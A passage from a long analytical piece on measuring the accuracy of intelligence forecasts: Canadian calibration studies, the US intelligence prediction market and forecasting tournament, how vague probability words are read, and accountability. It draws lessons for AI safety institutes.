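The 2,013 codable forecasts were again well calibrated, with good discrimination and some underconfidence. To test how much the uncodable forecasts might matter, the researchers gave each of them a probability of 50%, and the whole set still did much better than various kinds of guesswork. But because a 50% forecast always scores 0.25, the full set would have averaged 0.11 even if every codable forecast had been perfect, which is worse than the 0.074 of the 2014 study. When Mandel and Barnes treated the vague forecasts in that study the same way, its score rose from 0.074 to 0.097.

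If graders leave out vague forecasts, analysts can protect their record by being vague when they know least. An AI safety institute could do the same by writing that AI "could" enable a biological attack. Counting every vague forecast as 50% would remove most of that advantage.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed roughly a decade of this research. They found high accuracy and significant underconfidence whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers to their forecasts, so writing numbers down does not seem to explain the accuracy. But accuracy fell substantially when they allowed for readers interpreting the words in their own way. The score of 0.074 was calculated from numbers that ministers never saw. Mandel and Irwin recommend that agencies track their accuracy and put numbers in the reports readers receive.

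### Whether the questions were easy

Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the study in *Judging political judgment*, a commentary published beside the 2014 article, but doubted that its results were comparable with earlier ones. In Tetlock's own study of political experts, the best experts' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76%. But the experts had answered anonymously and had often forecast five or more years ahead. The Canadian analysts were accountable for their forecasts, 59% of which covered less than six months and 96% less than a year.

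More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning that the analysts gave 0% or 10% to events that did not happen and 90% or 100% to events that did. Tetlock and Mellers take this as a sign that many questions were easy. Experts had classed 55% of the questions as "harder", but Tetlock and Mellers ask, "Harder than what?" The experts also rated the questions after the events, when an outcome can look more predictable than it was. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash fatally in the East China Sea by a given date. If no clash occurs, a rater may call the question easy, although one nervous junior officer could have changed the answer.

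The two sample forecasts that Mandel and Barnes published support this worry. One was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months, and the other was that distrust would almost certainly stop a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance. Both are predictions of no change. Because the second is worded positively, it counts as an event that happened, so an even mix of "yes" and "no" outcomes does not show that the questions were hard. Comparing the analysts with a rule that always predicts no change would be a good test, but the 2014 article does not report that comparison.

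The later study offers some evidence against the objection. Forecasts that the secretariat had highlighted as key judgements were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts of 5% or less, or 95% or more, should have been the easiest, but they showed no better discrimination than the others. Both findings make it less likely that trivial questions alone produced the result. However, an analyst's certainty shows only how easy a question seemed, and key judgements can also predict that nothing will change.

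The people who judged the outcomes may also have influenced the result. The article does not mention hiding the analysts' wording from them, and an expert who reads that something was "almost certain" might interpret mixed evidence in the forecast's favour. They disagreed on 10% of the forecasts they both judged, while the analysts were on the wrong side of 50% in only 6% of cases. Some of those disagreements may have been about whether an outcome was clear, and those would matter less. Barnes, who had run the division, reviewed the difficulty ratings but did not judge outcomes.

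An average score can be fair and still hide the most important failure. Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts who were wrong only once, but missed World War III, should not expect public praise. The study period included the Arab uprisings of 2011, which transformed the region this division covered, but the article does not report separately how the analysts did on them.

### Whether the result applies to AI

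The Canadian analysts mostly forecast what governments and armed groups would do in the next few months, in a region that many of them had studied for years. Most alliances and governments survive any given six months, so it usually makes sense to start by expecting little change. That assumption would suit forecasts of AI capabilities poorly, because the British institute found those capabilities growing quickly. Questions about whether a particular government will use AI in an attack, or pass a law after one, are more like those the Canadian analysts answered.

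Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, found that at least 76% of the military technology forecasts they examined were accurate, and concluded that even long-term ones can be quite good. But the percentage depends on what counts as accurate, and it does not show whether forecasters who said 70% were right 70% of the time. The Canadian studies are good evidence that a government unit can score its own work, but much weaker evidence about how accurate an AI safety institute would be or whether it would also err on the side of caution.

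### Whether the scoring continued

The forecasts in the 2014 article end in 2011, and the new analyses that Mandel and Irwin published ten years later reused data from the earlier phases. In June 2020 the Canadian government released Mandel and Barnes's 1,514 scored forecasts as open data, with the probability, outcome and Brier score of each, and planned no updates. The dataset's description does not list the text of the forecasts, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but apparently not whether the outcomes were judged correctly. There is no public sign that the secretariat still scores its work.

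No other intelligence service appears to have published comparable figures for its routine reports. The CIA studied the validity of its own estimates in the 1950s, as Gideon Manger and Sanne van der Weide recount in RIEAS's *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025). Their study is the nearest recent equivalent, but its 105 assessments come from qualification courses for Dutch military analysts between 2018 and 2023, and many gave a 50% chance, which the Canadian analysts rarely did. Manger and van der Weide also rated how well each assessment followed American standards of analytic rigour. More rigorous assessments were more likely to predict events successfully, but rigour was only weakly related to the precision of the probabilities. This may be because the American rating scale did not suit Dutch work or because so many forecasts were 50%. If the link really is weak,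 an agency that checks only whether its analysts followed the proper method will learn little about whether their probabilities are right.

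## The US intelligence prediction market and forecasting tournament, and why they were dropped

The Canadian record exists because one division head decided to keep it. American intelligence agencies made a larger attempt in 2010, when they began two programmes for collecting and grading numerical forecasts of world events. One was a prediction market on a classified network, where people with security clearances traded shares in possible outcomes. The other was a tournament in which outside research teams competed to find the most accurate way of combining many people's forecasts. Both seemed to work well, but the reports policymakers read hardly ever included the results. The tournament ended in 2015, and the market's funding ran out in 2020.

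### The classified market

Suppose a share pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, and nothing otherwise. If the share trades at 60 cents, the price implies about a 60% chance of a test. A trader who believes the chance is 80% has a reason to buy, and buying raises the price.

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market worked this way, but used points instead of dollars to avoid conflicts of interest. An analytic standards office under the Director of National Intelligence launched it with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*). The idea was already sensitive because in 2003 the Pentagon's research agency had announced a market in geopolitical events, and a controversy about betting on national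 security ended it after one day.

Taking part in the new market was voluntary. By one estimate, 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on it, an average of 44 each.

### The tournament and what made the winners accurate

IARPA also funded the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament. Competing teams received about 100 to 150 questions each year, according to Horowitz in *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3*. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers from outside government, most of whom answered prediction polls, in which people simply state a probability.

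The project trained its forecasters to recognise common biases and to start from base rates. A forecaster estimating whether Russia will use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, for instance, would start from the fact that no country has used one in war since 1945, then adjust for Russia's defeats and threats. The project also put some forecasters into teams, and found that both training and teamwork improved accuracy.

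Each year the project also grouped the top 2% of its forecasters into teams of "superforecasters". Their scores did not slip back towards the average the following year, which suggests that at least part of their success was skill rather than luck.

Finally, the project combined the forecasts with a formula that gave more weight to people with better records, then moved the result away from 50%. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, an article by a former British intelligence officer, gives the example of an average of 80% becoming 95%, and one of 30% becoming 15%. The adjustment resembles the Canadian correction for underconfidence, but its purpose is to account for evidence being spread across forecasters. Suppose five people each hold a different piece of evidence that an attack is coming, and each says 70%. Someone who held all five pieces would be more confident than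 any of them, so the average of 70% is too low even if each person judged their own evidence perfectly.

The Good Judgment Project was 35% to 72% more accurate than the other four teams, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of it. That lead reflects all the project's methods together, so it does not show how much training or teamwork contributed. The effect of the project's formula for combining forecasts is easier to see. In the tournament's third year, a plain average of the project's forecasts was notably less accurate than the classified market on the same questions, while its best formula was about a third more accurate than the market. Superforecasters seem to have needed the formula less, since the next year a market made up only of them was about as accurate as the formula applied to the wider group, with no detectable difference.

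### Where the 30% claim comes from

The best-known claim about the tournament is that superforecasters using public information beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. It comes from a Washington Post column of 1 November 2013, in which David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better" than the average intelligence analyst, who could see intercepted messages and other secrets.

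The column did not give the data behind the figure. People often link the figure to a later study by IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues, but Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than a fifth of that study's questions had closed when the column appeared. They suggest that Ignatius may have seen the previous year's results, but say they do not know.

Goldstein's study compared the Good Judgment Project with the classified market on 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), the most careful public examination of this result, gives several reasons why it does not support the popular claim.

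First, the winning forecasts came from a formula applied to a large pool of volunteers, only a few dozen of whom were superforecasters. The company has since confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only group. But in 2017 members of the project had described the result as a win for superforecasters, which probably helped spread the misunderstanding that superforecasters alone had produced it.

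The study compared two ways of combining forecasts as well as two groups of people. When the project's volunteers used a prediction market, as the officials did, the two markets were about equally accurate. A market needs many active traders to correct wrong prices, and a classified network limits who can trade. The officials might have done much better if the agencies had asked them for probabilities and weighted the answers by past accuracy, but the study did not test that.

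Two further objections concern the scoring. The researchers picked the winning formula after seeing how all the candidates performed, which usually flatters the winner. They replied that several other formulas were within 2% of it, so this probably matters little. The scoring method also gave forecasters a reason to overstate the chance of events that would close a question early. The project had rewarded its volunteers under that method, but the officials traded under a different one, so the comparison may have favoured the volunteers.

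Also, no one outside the agencies knows how many of the officials were answering questions in their own field. If an expert on the Horn of Africa bets on the price of the rouble, the result doesn't test their expertise.

The data support the narrower claim that the forecasts of a large group of volunteers without classified information, combined by a good formula, beat a market of officials with security clearances by about a third. This is still striking, since the officials could have used everything the volunteers knew. The result does not show that a typical superforecaster is better than a typical analyst, or that secret information is useless.

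### The market against ordinary intelligence reports

Policymakers read reports, not market prices, so a comparison between the market and finished reports would be more useful to them. Stastny and Lehner published one in 2018. They posted 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports as questions on the market. Each report represented the consensus of analysts from several agencies.

The reports expressed their forecasts in words, often vague ones. Stastny and Lehner give the invented example of a report that a country will be "more at risk of widespread internal violence". The matching question on the prediction market asks whether, by a certain date, fighting between two named groups will kill at least 100 people within a week, including at least ten on each side. Of the 99 questions, 71 were this precise, and 28 kept the reports' loose wording.

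To get probabilities from the reports, the researchers recruited five experienced analysts who had not written them. For each question, an analyst first gave a personal forecast, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied. The analyst then revised that estimate in light of later news and gave a new personal forecast. Most questions had only two or three analysts.

On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from what happened, and those inferred from the reports were 42 points away. The market had the advantage of newer information, because its questions opened 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. But its lead was no larger on questions with longer delays, and it was still more accurate when readers updated the reports' forecasts with recent news. Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was more accurate and that better information explained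 only part of the difference.

*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) reanalysed the same data using Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Report, as interpreted with later news | 0.238 |
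| Report, as first interpreted | 0.252 |

The five readers worked alone, and their own forecasts were as accurate as the market's. After reading the reports, they did slightly better than the market, though that difference could be chance. If individuals can match the market, the "wisdom of crowds" may not explain why it was more accurate than the reports.

Mandel's main objection is that the readers could not have kept their own opinions out of their interpretations. They had just made their own forecasts on the same question and the same scale, and their forecasts and interpretations were clearly correlated (0.52). The reports also looked more accurate when a better forecaster had interpreted them. On that view, the study compared the market with five analysts doing an awkward task, rather than with the people who wrote the reports.

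This objection is serious but not conclusive. A sensible reader will often agree with a sensible report, so some correlation would appear even if the readers had been perfectly disciplined. The almost perfect link (0.98) between a reader's skill and the apparent accuracy of the reports is based on only five people. Lehner and Stastny published a reply in 2019.

The readers' disagreements are harder to dismiss. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their interpretations of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points. One experienced analyst might have taken a report to mean 20% and another 70%, much as Kent's colleagues disagreed in 1951. Such disagreement makes the reports' score unreliable, but it is also a serious criticism of them.

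Both methods tended to overstate how likely events were. Of the 15 events to which the market gave a probability between 60% and 80%, only 4 happened. For the reports, 8 of 24 did. The Canadian correction would have made these forecasts worse. The way the researchers wrote the questions may partly explain the overestimates. "Widespread violence" can occur without 100 deaths in a week, so a precise question may describe a less likely event than the vague sentence it replaces.

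Mandel notes that traders in the market also chose which questions to answer and when, and quickly learned whether they had been right. Analysts usually have to answer a policymaker's question by a deadline. Mandel writes that the data so far "neither confirm, nor deny" that the market was better than ordinary analysis. He recommends giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, then varying one feature at a time.

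### What officials said about why the forecasts went unused

The agencies could have used the market as a second opinion without believing it was better than their analysts. But one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates cited the market over its lifetime, or one or two a year. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but none of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use forecasts from prediction polls in finished reports.

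Samotin and colleagues held 25 half-hour interviews between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees had worked in government for a median of 12 years, in posts ranging from regional analyst to National Security Advisor. The researchers used earlier scholarship to draw up five possible explanations for the lack of use, then judged which of them, possibly several, each person's answers supported.

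| Obstacle | Interviewees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 15 | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest | 14 | 56% |
| Doubts or ignorance about accuracy | 12 | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 2 | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 2 | 8% |

The gap between the top three explanations and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the top three could easily differ in another sample.

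The main question in the interviews was also how best to ensure that new forecasting initiatives outlast the research stage and become permanent, rather than why the market had failed. The researchers mostly inferred past obstacles from this advice, so a remark that a programme needs a senior sponsor could count as evidence that decision-makers had lacked interest. They found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and acknowledge that these people may be unrepresentative and may be wrong about the causes. Horowitz had also published research with the leaders of the Good Judgment Project, so he was not a neutral observer.

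Still, the history of the market supports the bureaucratic explanation. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, agreed to run the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their job, which was research. No other office took it on, and the money ran out. One interviewee attributed this to shared responsibility, which left no one accountable.

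Individual analysts also had little to gain from citing the market and possibly something to lose. It counted a junior official's forecast as much as a senior expert's, which threatened people who had built careers on their expertise. One interviewee thought middle managers would fear a record of where they had been wrong. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that, in their experience, many people in the agencies resisted measuring accuracy scientifically and preferred to have colleagues review the quality of the analysis. Whether such fears are justified depends on how people behave when they must answer for results, which researchers have studied in experiments.

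Some officials did not know that the market made good forecasts. One former analyst had thought it was a pastime for "people who were bored" and had no real job. Another interviewee thought the agencies had introduced it too early, before Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* made such methods widely known.

Sixty percent of the interviewees said analysts should have to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. Supporters thought this would bring dissent into the open and make it harder for officials to choose only the evidence they liked. Opponents predicted that analysts would treat the rule as a formality, or resist the system because it was forced on them. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), which appears to use the same interviews, describes a milder rule that almost everyone accepted. Analysts could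 ignore the crowd's forecast, but if they disagreed with it, they would have to say why.

### Whether a better probability would change a decision

Many of the interviewees who mentioned a lack of interest had a deeper criticism than that policymakers are busy. One argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%.

A calculation shows why this is often true. Suppose a minister can spend £10 million to prevent an attack that would cause £200 million of damage. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 5%, so the minister should pay whether the forecast is 20% or 40%. In real decisions the damage is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from £50 million to £5 billion, learning that the probability is 40% instead of 20% removes only a small part of the minister's uncertainty. Leaders also have to consider alliances,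 law and public opinion, which the calculation leaves out.

People often seem to ignore such numbers even when they matter. Samotin and colleagues cite a study in which telling homeowners their flood risk barely changed their willingness to buy flood insurance.

A second criticism, from one interviewee, was that the designers of forecasting systems concentrated on "asking things that can be measured", and so made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful". For example, the president of the country in the invented report about internal violence might want to know whether the state is falling apart, and why. The market can estimate how likely it is that a particular kind of battle will kill 100 people in a week, but the country could collapse without such a battle, or have one and recover. Similarly, an AI safety institute could forecast how many AI-related incidents a public database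 will list next year, but the government needs to know whether it could control an AI system that tried to escape.

A probability alone also does not explain the risk. An official told that the chance of a coup is 35% still does not know what is causing the risk, what would change it or what the government could do about it. Another interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret probabilities without the reasoning behind them, which neither American programme systematically collected.

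Supporters of forecasting have a reasonable answer to the first criticism. If the same protection cost £60 million, it would be worth buying only if the chance of an attack were above 30%, so a minister should refuse it at 20% and pay for it at 40%. If the true figure is 40% but the minister is told 20%, the minister gives up a measure worth, on average, £20 million more than it costs. Analysts write for many readers and cannot know which of them face a decision near the threshold, but a public number lets each reader apply their own threshold.

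Probabilities can also matter in the largest decisions. According to Arc Digital, Tetlock thinks it was reasonable to conclude in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but that the agencies were too certain. A lower probability might not have met the threshold for war. Nobody can test that, and leaders who wanted war might have gone ahead anyway, but the number plausibly mattered. A change in a forecast can also be useful. If the probability rises from 20% to 40% in a week, an official knows which issue to examine, even if neither figure alone would have prompted action.

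The criticism about measurable questions is harder to answer. One response is to break a large question into several smaller ones. For the unstable country, these might cover army defections, food prices and embassy closures. Interviewees also suggested taking questions from the National Security Strategy or from National Security Council requests, so that forecasters would work on what policymakers care about. These changes would probably help, but someone must still judge what the answers together imply about the large question, and no score will show whether that judgement was right.

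Written analysis can explain the reasons behind a forecast, which a number alone does not. In Stastny and Lehner's study, readers sometimes moved their own forecast away from the one they thought the report implied. This happened in 37 cases, and the reader became more accurate in 32 of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that a report's explanation can be useful even when its forecast is wrong. Samotin and colleagues therefore recommend using crowd forecasts to complement analysis, not replace it.

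They also doubt that the lack of interest was permanent. Most of the interviewees who raised it thought that one or two senior "champions" could solve the problem, for example by asking to see a crowd forecast in the president's daily briefing, which would give analysts a reason to cite the system. This may be right, but the market ran for about ten years without such a champion. Policymakers may not have known how useful the forecasts could be, or they may have seen them and found they did not need them. The interviews do not show which explanation is correct. CNAS (2017), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that better forecasts are not enough, because agencies also need a way to work out how badly each outcome would affect them and the flexibility to act when a forecast changes.

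### Cosmic Bazaar and the American successor

The British government started its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020, using prediction polls instead of a market. Civil servants, diplomats and intelligence analysts forecast anonymously, comment on one another's reasoning and see a ranking of users by accuracy, but receive no prize. According to Arc Digital, forecasters use only public information, and 30 to 40 questions are open at any time.

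By April 2021, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. By November, the number of forecasts had reached 19,000. Ciocca and colleagues present the platform as a possible model for the United States and praise its "amazing results" in attracting users across government.

The American market had about three times as many forecasters as Cosmic Bazaar and ten times as many forecasts, but almost nobody cited it. A better test than the number of users would be whether British ministers or analysts use Cosmic Bazaar's forecasts, and whether those forecasts are accurate. Arc Digital reports that the results are not public and that it was too early to judge the platform's impact. The design does avoid two weaknesses of the American market, since polls do not need constant trading and an unclassified system can include many more people,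 but it does not guarantee that anyone will act on the forecasts.

In autumn 2021 a deputy director of national intelligence announced that the National Intelligence Council planned a successor, and in February 2022 a public platform called INFER opened. The University of Maryland's intelligence research laboratory ran it with a software company, Cultivate Labs. Its first questions covered AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and the effects of climate change, and the laboratory planned to share the results with American policymakers. Two more platforms, for federal agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, were due later that year.

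Arc Digital's article is undated, but it discusses Russia's repeated defeats in the war in Ukraine. It reports that the American intelligence agencies had no active forecasting tournaments. Either the planned internal platforms had not opened, or the author did not know of them. These accounts are too old to show whether INFER, its internal counterparts or Cosmic Bazaar are still running in 2026.

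Interviewees most often named the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) as the best place for a new American forecasting system, followed by the National Intelligence Council. Jay Clayton's promise to confine ODNI to oversight and coordination could count for or against putting the system there, because a platform shared by all the agencies is a form of coordination, but someone at ODNI would have to run it. The last platform closed because nobody would run it.

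On average, the interviewees gave a 74% chance that the American government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years, or by 2032 at the latest. The question did not define "adopt", so the forecast may be hard to score.

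## Experiments on vague wording and on answering for results

Agencies that resist scored forecasts usually make two objections. One is that numbers look more precise than the evidence justifies, so readers may trust them too much. The other is that a record of accuracy would give politicians a new way to assign blame, which some officials in the American interviews also feared. Researchers have tested parts of both objections and have better evidence on numbers than on blame.

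### The case for using words

In 2007 the National Intelligence Council defended its use of a scale of words for likelihood by writing that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it does not condone using percentages to express likelihood in its reports. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction.

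Suppose a minister asks whether a hostile state will use AI to shut down a power grid next year. The analyst cannot look up how often such states have done this. "Unlikely" and "30%" would come from the same rough judgement, but the minister might think someone had calculated the 30%.

Tetlock and Mellers reply that readers can't tell from vague wording how uncertain the analyst is. "Quite possible" could mean one chance in ten or seven in ten, and an analyst who means that whole range could write it down. They take more seriously the objection that many events are unique, so no table of past frequencies applies. They answer that an agency makes many forecasts about unique events and can check how well calibrated those forecasts are as a group.

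### How readers interpret probability words

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the case to illustrate the harm vague wording can do.

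Experiments show the same problem on a larger scale. When researchers ask people to turn "might", "possibly" or "likely" into numbers, the answers vary widely. Experienced analysts also disagree, as the readers in the American market study did.

An official list of probability terms should help if its ranges match how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, compared official lists with lists they built from evidence of how people interpret each term. Readers understood the evidence-based lists better than those of the US National Intelligence Council, UK Defence Intelligence and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A government could therefore make its assessments clearer without printing numbers, by testing terms such as "realistic possibility" on readers and replacing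 those they misunderstand. Printing the number beside the word would be simpler, since readers would not need to know the list.

### How much accuracy rounding loses

If Lowenthal is right that the difference between 60% and 70% means little, replacing both with "likely" should do no harm. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this with 888,328 Good Judgment Project forecasts, which 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015.

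The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into categories, moved each forecast to the middle of its category, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. On the current American scale, for example, 47% became 50%, the midpoint of "roughly even chance". They repeated this with three categories, to imitate reports that give only low, moderate or high confidence. They also used two categories, to imitate phrases such as "we assess that", which imply only that something is more likely than not.

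| Wording imitated | Categories | Increase in error, all forecasters: mean (median) | Increase in error, superforecasters: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present American scale | 7 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6% (2%) |
| Older scale with equal categories | 7 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40% (10%) |
| Confidence levels | 3 | 12% (7%) | 236% (55%) |
| "We assess that" | 2 | 31% (22%) | 562% (142%) |

The largest percentages reflect small absolute changes, because superforecasters' errors were small to begin with. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 2% chance to an event that does not happen, for a score of 0.0004. Rounding to two categories changes the forecast to 25% and the score to 0.0625, which is about 156 times worse but still good.

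Using the present American scale would make most forecasters only slightly less accurate, raising an average score of 0.153 to about 0.154. The study is therefore a weak argument against a well-designed scale, but a much stronger one against phrases that give no likelihood at all. Agencies still use such phrases. The 2017 American assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election printed a seven-level scale, but none of its key judgements used the scale's terms. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers had to guess what probabilities the agencies meant.

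The calculation also leaves out misreading, because it assumes that every reader knows the scale and takes each word to mean the middle of its range. Kennedy's mistake would not appear in the figures, so using words probably does more harm than they show.

The results count against the claim that finer detail is only noise, because discarding noise would not have made the scores worse. When the researchers rounded forecasts into seven equal categories, superforecasters lost accuracy in every part of the scale. Other forecasters did too, except at the extremes, where rounding slightly improved the score on the typical question. This suggests that some people had been overconfident. Forecasting skill, effort and training in probability mattered more to who benefited from precision than education and skill with numbers, which made little difference. Few forecasters tried to be very precise,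 since about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of 5%.

Mellers, a co-author, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision "can be real", but that broad categories discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters. Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. This matters for AI catastrophes because the British term "remote chance" covers both 0.1% and 4%, and a 4% risk is 40 times as serious as a 0.1% risk of the same harm. But forecasters in the tournament made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the study does not show that anyone can tell a 0.1% chance from a 4% chance when the event may be decades away.

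### Whether numbers make officials overconfident

Even accurate numbers could do harm if officials trusted them too much. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges, most of them senior officers, and on 3,017 members of the public.

In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed operation, such as a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others read that there was a 65% chance. They then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who saw them should have been more willing to act and less willing to wait.

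The opposite happened in the clearest case. Among 199 officials who read only this hostage story, using numbers instead of words lowered average support for acting from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The other 208 officials each read three stories, about the hostages, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Across all three, numbers lowered their support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance, but in the same version of the hostage story it fell by 0.92. Members of the public were also more cautious with numbers.

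This is good evidence that numbers do not make officials rush into action, but weaker evidence that they make officials more careful. Some readers may have taken "likely" to mean more than 65% and supported the rescue more because they thought the odds were better. In that case, the number only corrected their estimate. Caution is also not always right, since hostages may die while officials wait. People who saw numbers felt only slightly more confident in their ability to judge the uncertainty, and that difference could be due to chance.

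The second experiment supports the agencies on a different point, because using numbers instead of words magnified overconfidence, especially among the people who were worst at the task. The 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public estimated probabilities themselves, half with percentages and half with seven verbal terms. Most of the 35 questions were factual, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. A possible reason, which the researchers suggested beforehand, is that people who are nearly sure but want to show some doubt might write 95%, whereas on the verbal scale they could choose "very likely", which can mean as little as 80%.

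This seems to conflict with the rounding study, where numbers carried useful information. But many of the tournament's forecasters had trained, practised and learned how their forecasts turned out, while the officials answered a single survey. Numbers may help people who have learned how often they are wrong and expose overconfidence in those who have not.

Training may not need to take long. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. But the training must correct the right error. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling everyone to beware of overconfidence may make them underconfident. The Canadian analysts were already too cautious, so such a warning would probably have made their forecasts worse. An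 agency cannot know whether its analysts are overconfident or too cautious until it scores their forecasts.

### How agencies respond to alternating blame

Critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to connect the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, then for reading too much into the evidence on Iraq when they concluded that it had weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". After missing a threat, an agency becomes quicker to warn. It then gains a reputation for false alarms, so it becomes slower to warn until it misses another threat.

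Suppose an agency reviews 100 reports of suspicious activity, of which 20 come before real attacks.

| Agency's approach | Attacks it warns about | Attacks it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to warn | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Quick to warn | 18 | 2 | 40 |
| Quick to warn, with better analysis | 18 | 2 | 20 |

An agency that moves from the first approach to the second has fewer misses but more false alarms, and is no better at telling dangerous activity from harmless activity. Blame can lead it to switch back and forth between the two without reaching the third, which requires better analysis or evidence.

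Blame also affects how analysts write. Tetlock and Mellers argue that a rational agency in this position will be as informative as it honestly can while keeping its estimates as "open-ended, and nonfalsifiable as it can get away with". Their invented example is an estimate that North Korea will quite likely go on making threats, but that a change of leader raises the possibility of a sharp turn towards either confrontation or conciliation. The agency could present this estimate as a success after a war, a reform programme or no change at all. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because people who know what happened exaggerate how predictable it was.

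Agreed measures of accuracy might break the cycle. An agency accused of incompetence after one failure could point to its record on hundreds of forecasts. It could also find out which training and methods improve accuracy, instead of just adjusting how readily it warns. And it could answer the suspicion that its analysts slant their estimates for political reasons, because the Brier score penalises exaggerating a threat as much as understating it. In the United States, for example, liberals suspect conservative analysts of having exaggerated the danger from Iraq, and conservatives suspect liberal analysts of playing down the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes.

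Politicians would then have to decide openly how many false alarms they will accept to avoid one miss. If they think even a 1% chance of a nuclear attack justifies action, they could say so publicly instead of pressing analysts to call the chance 20%. Tetlock and Mellers admit that few politicians want this responsibility, since none wants to be on record as accepting any risk of missing such an attack.

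Tetlock and Mellers also acknowledge that the first agency to publish its scores might lose credibility for revealing its mistakes, or look worse than a prediction market. They add that some politicians may want to keep the blame game because they can use intelligence when in power and attack it when in opposition. They call their estimate of how much accuracy agencies would gain "purely speculative". Their account of the cycle is plausible, but it is based on psychology and a few famous failures, and they cite no agency that has escaped the cycle by publishing its scores.

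In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) draws partly on experiments with hundreds of officials to argue that analysts can state explicit probabilities in a "politically defensible" way. Such experiments can show how people judge an analyst in an imagined case, but not how a legislature would treat an agency after a real attack.

### Why laboratory studies favoured process accountability

Scoring forecasts holds analysts accountable for outcomes, whereas most intelligence agencies hold them accountable for their process. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) sets out the case for each. Judging analysts by outcomes seems unfair when they are punished for events they could not foresee, and people find ways to manipulate scores. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose each year, the managers changed the timing of shipments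 and paid early for services to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. Analysts might describe a wrong forecast as "just off on timing" or hide useful information from colleagues. But accountability for process can become a ritual in which analysts spend their effort looking rigorous. Scores can also protect a dissenter whose unpopular forecast turns out to be right.

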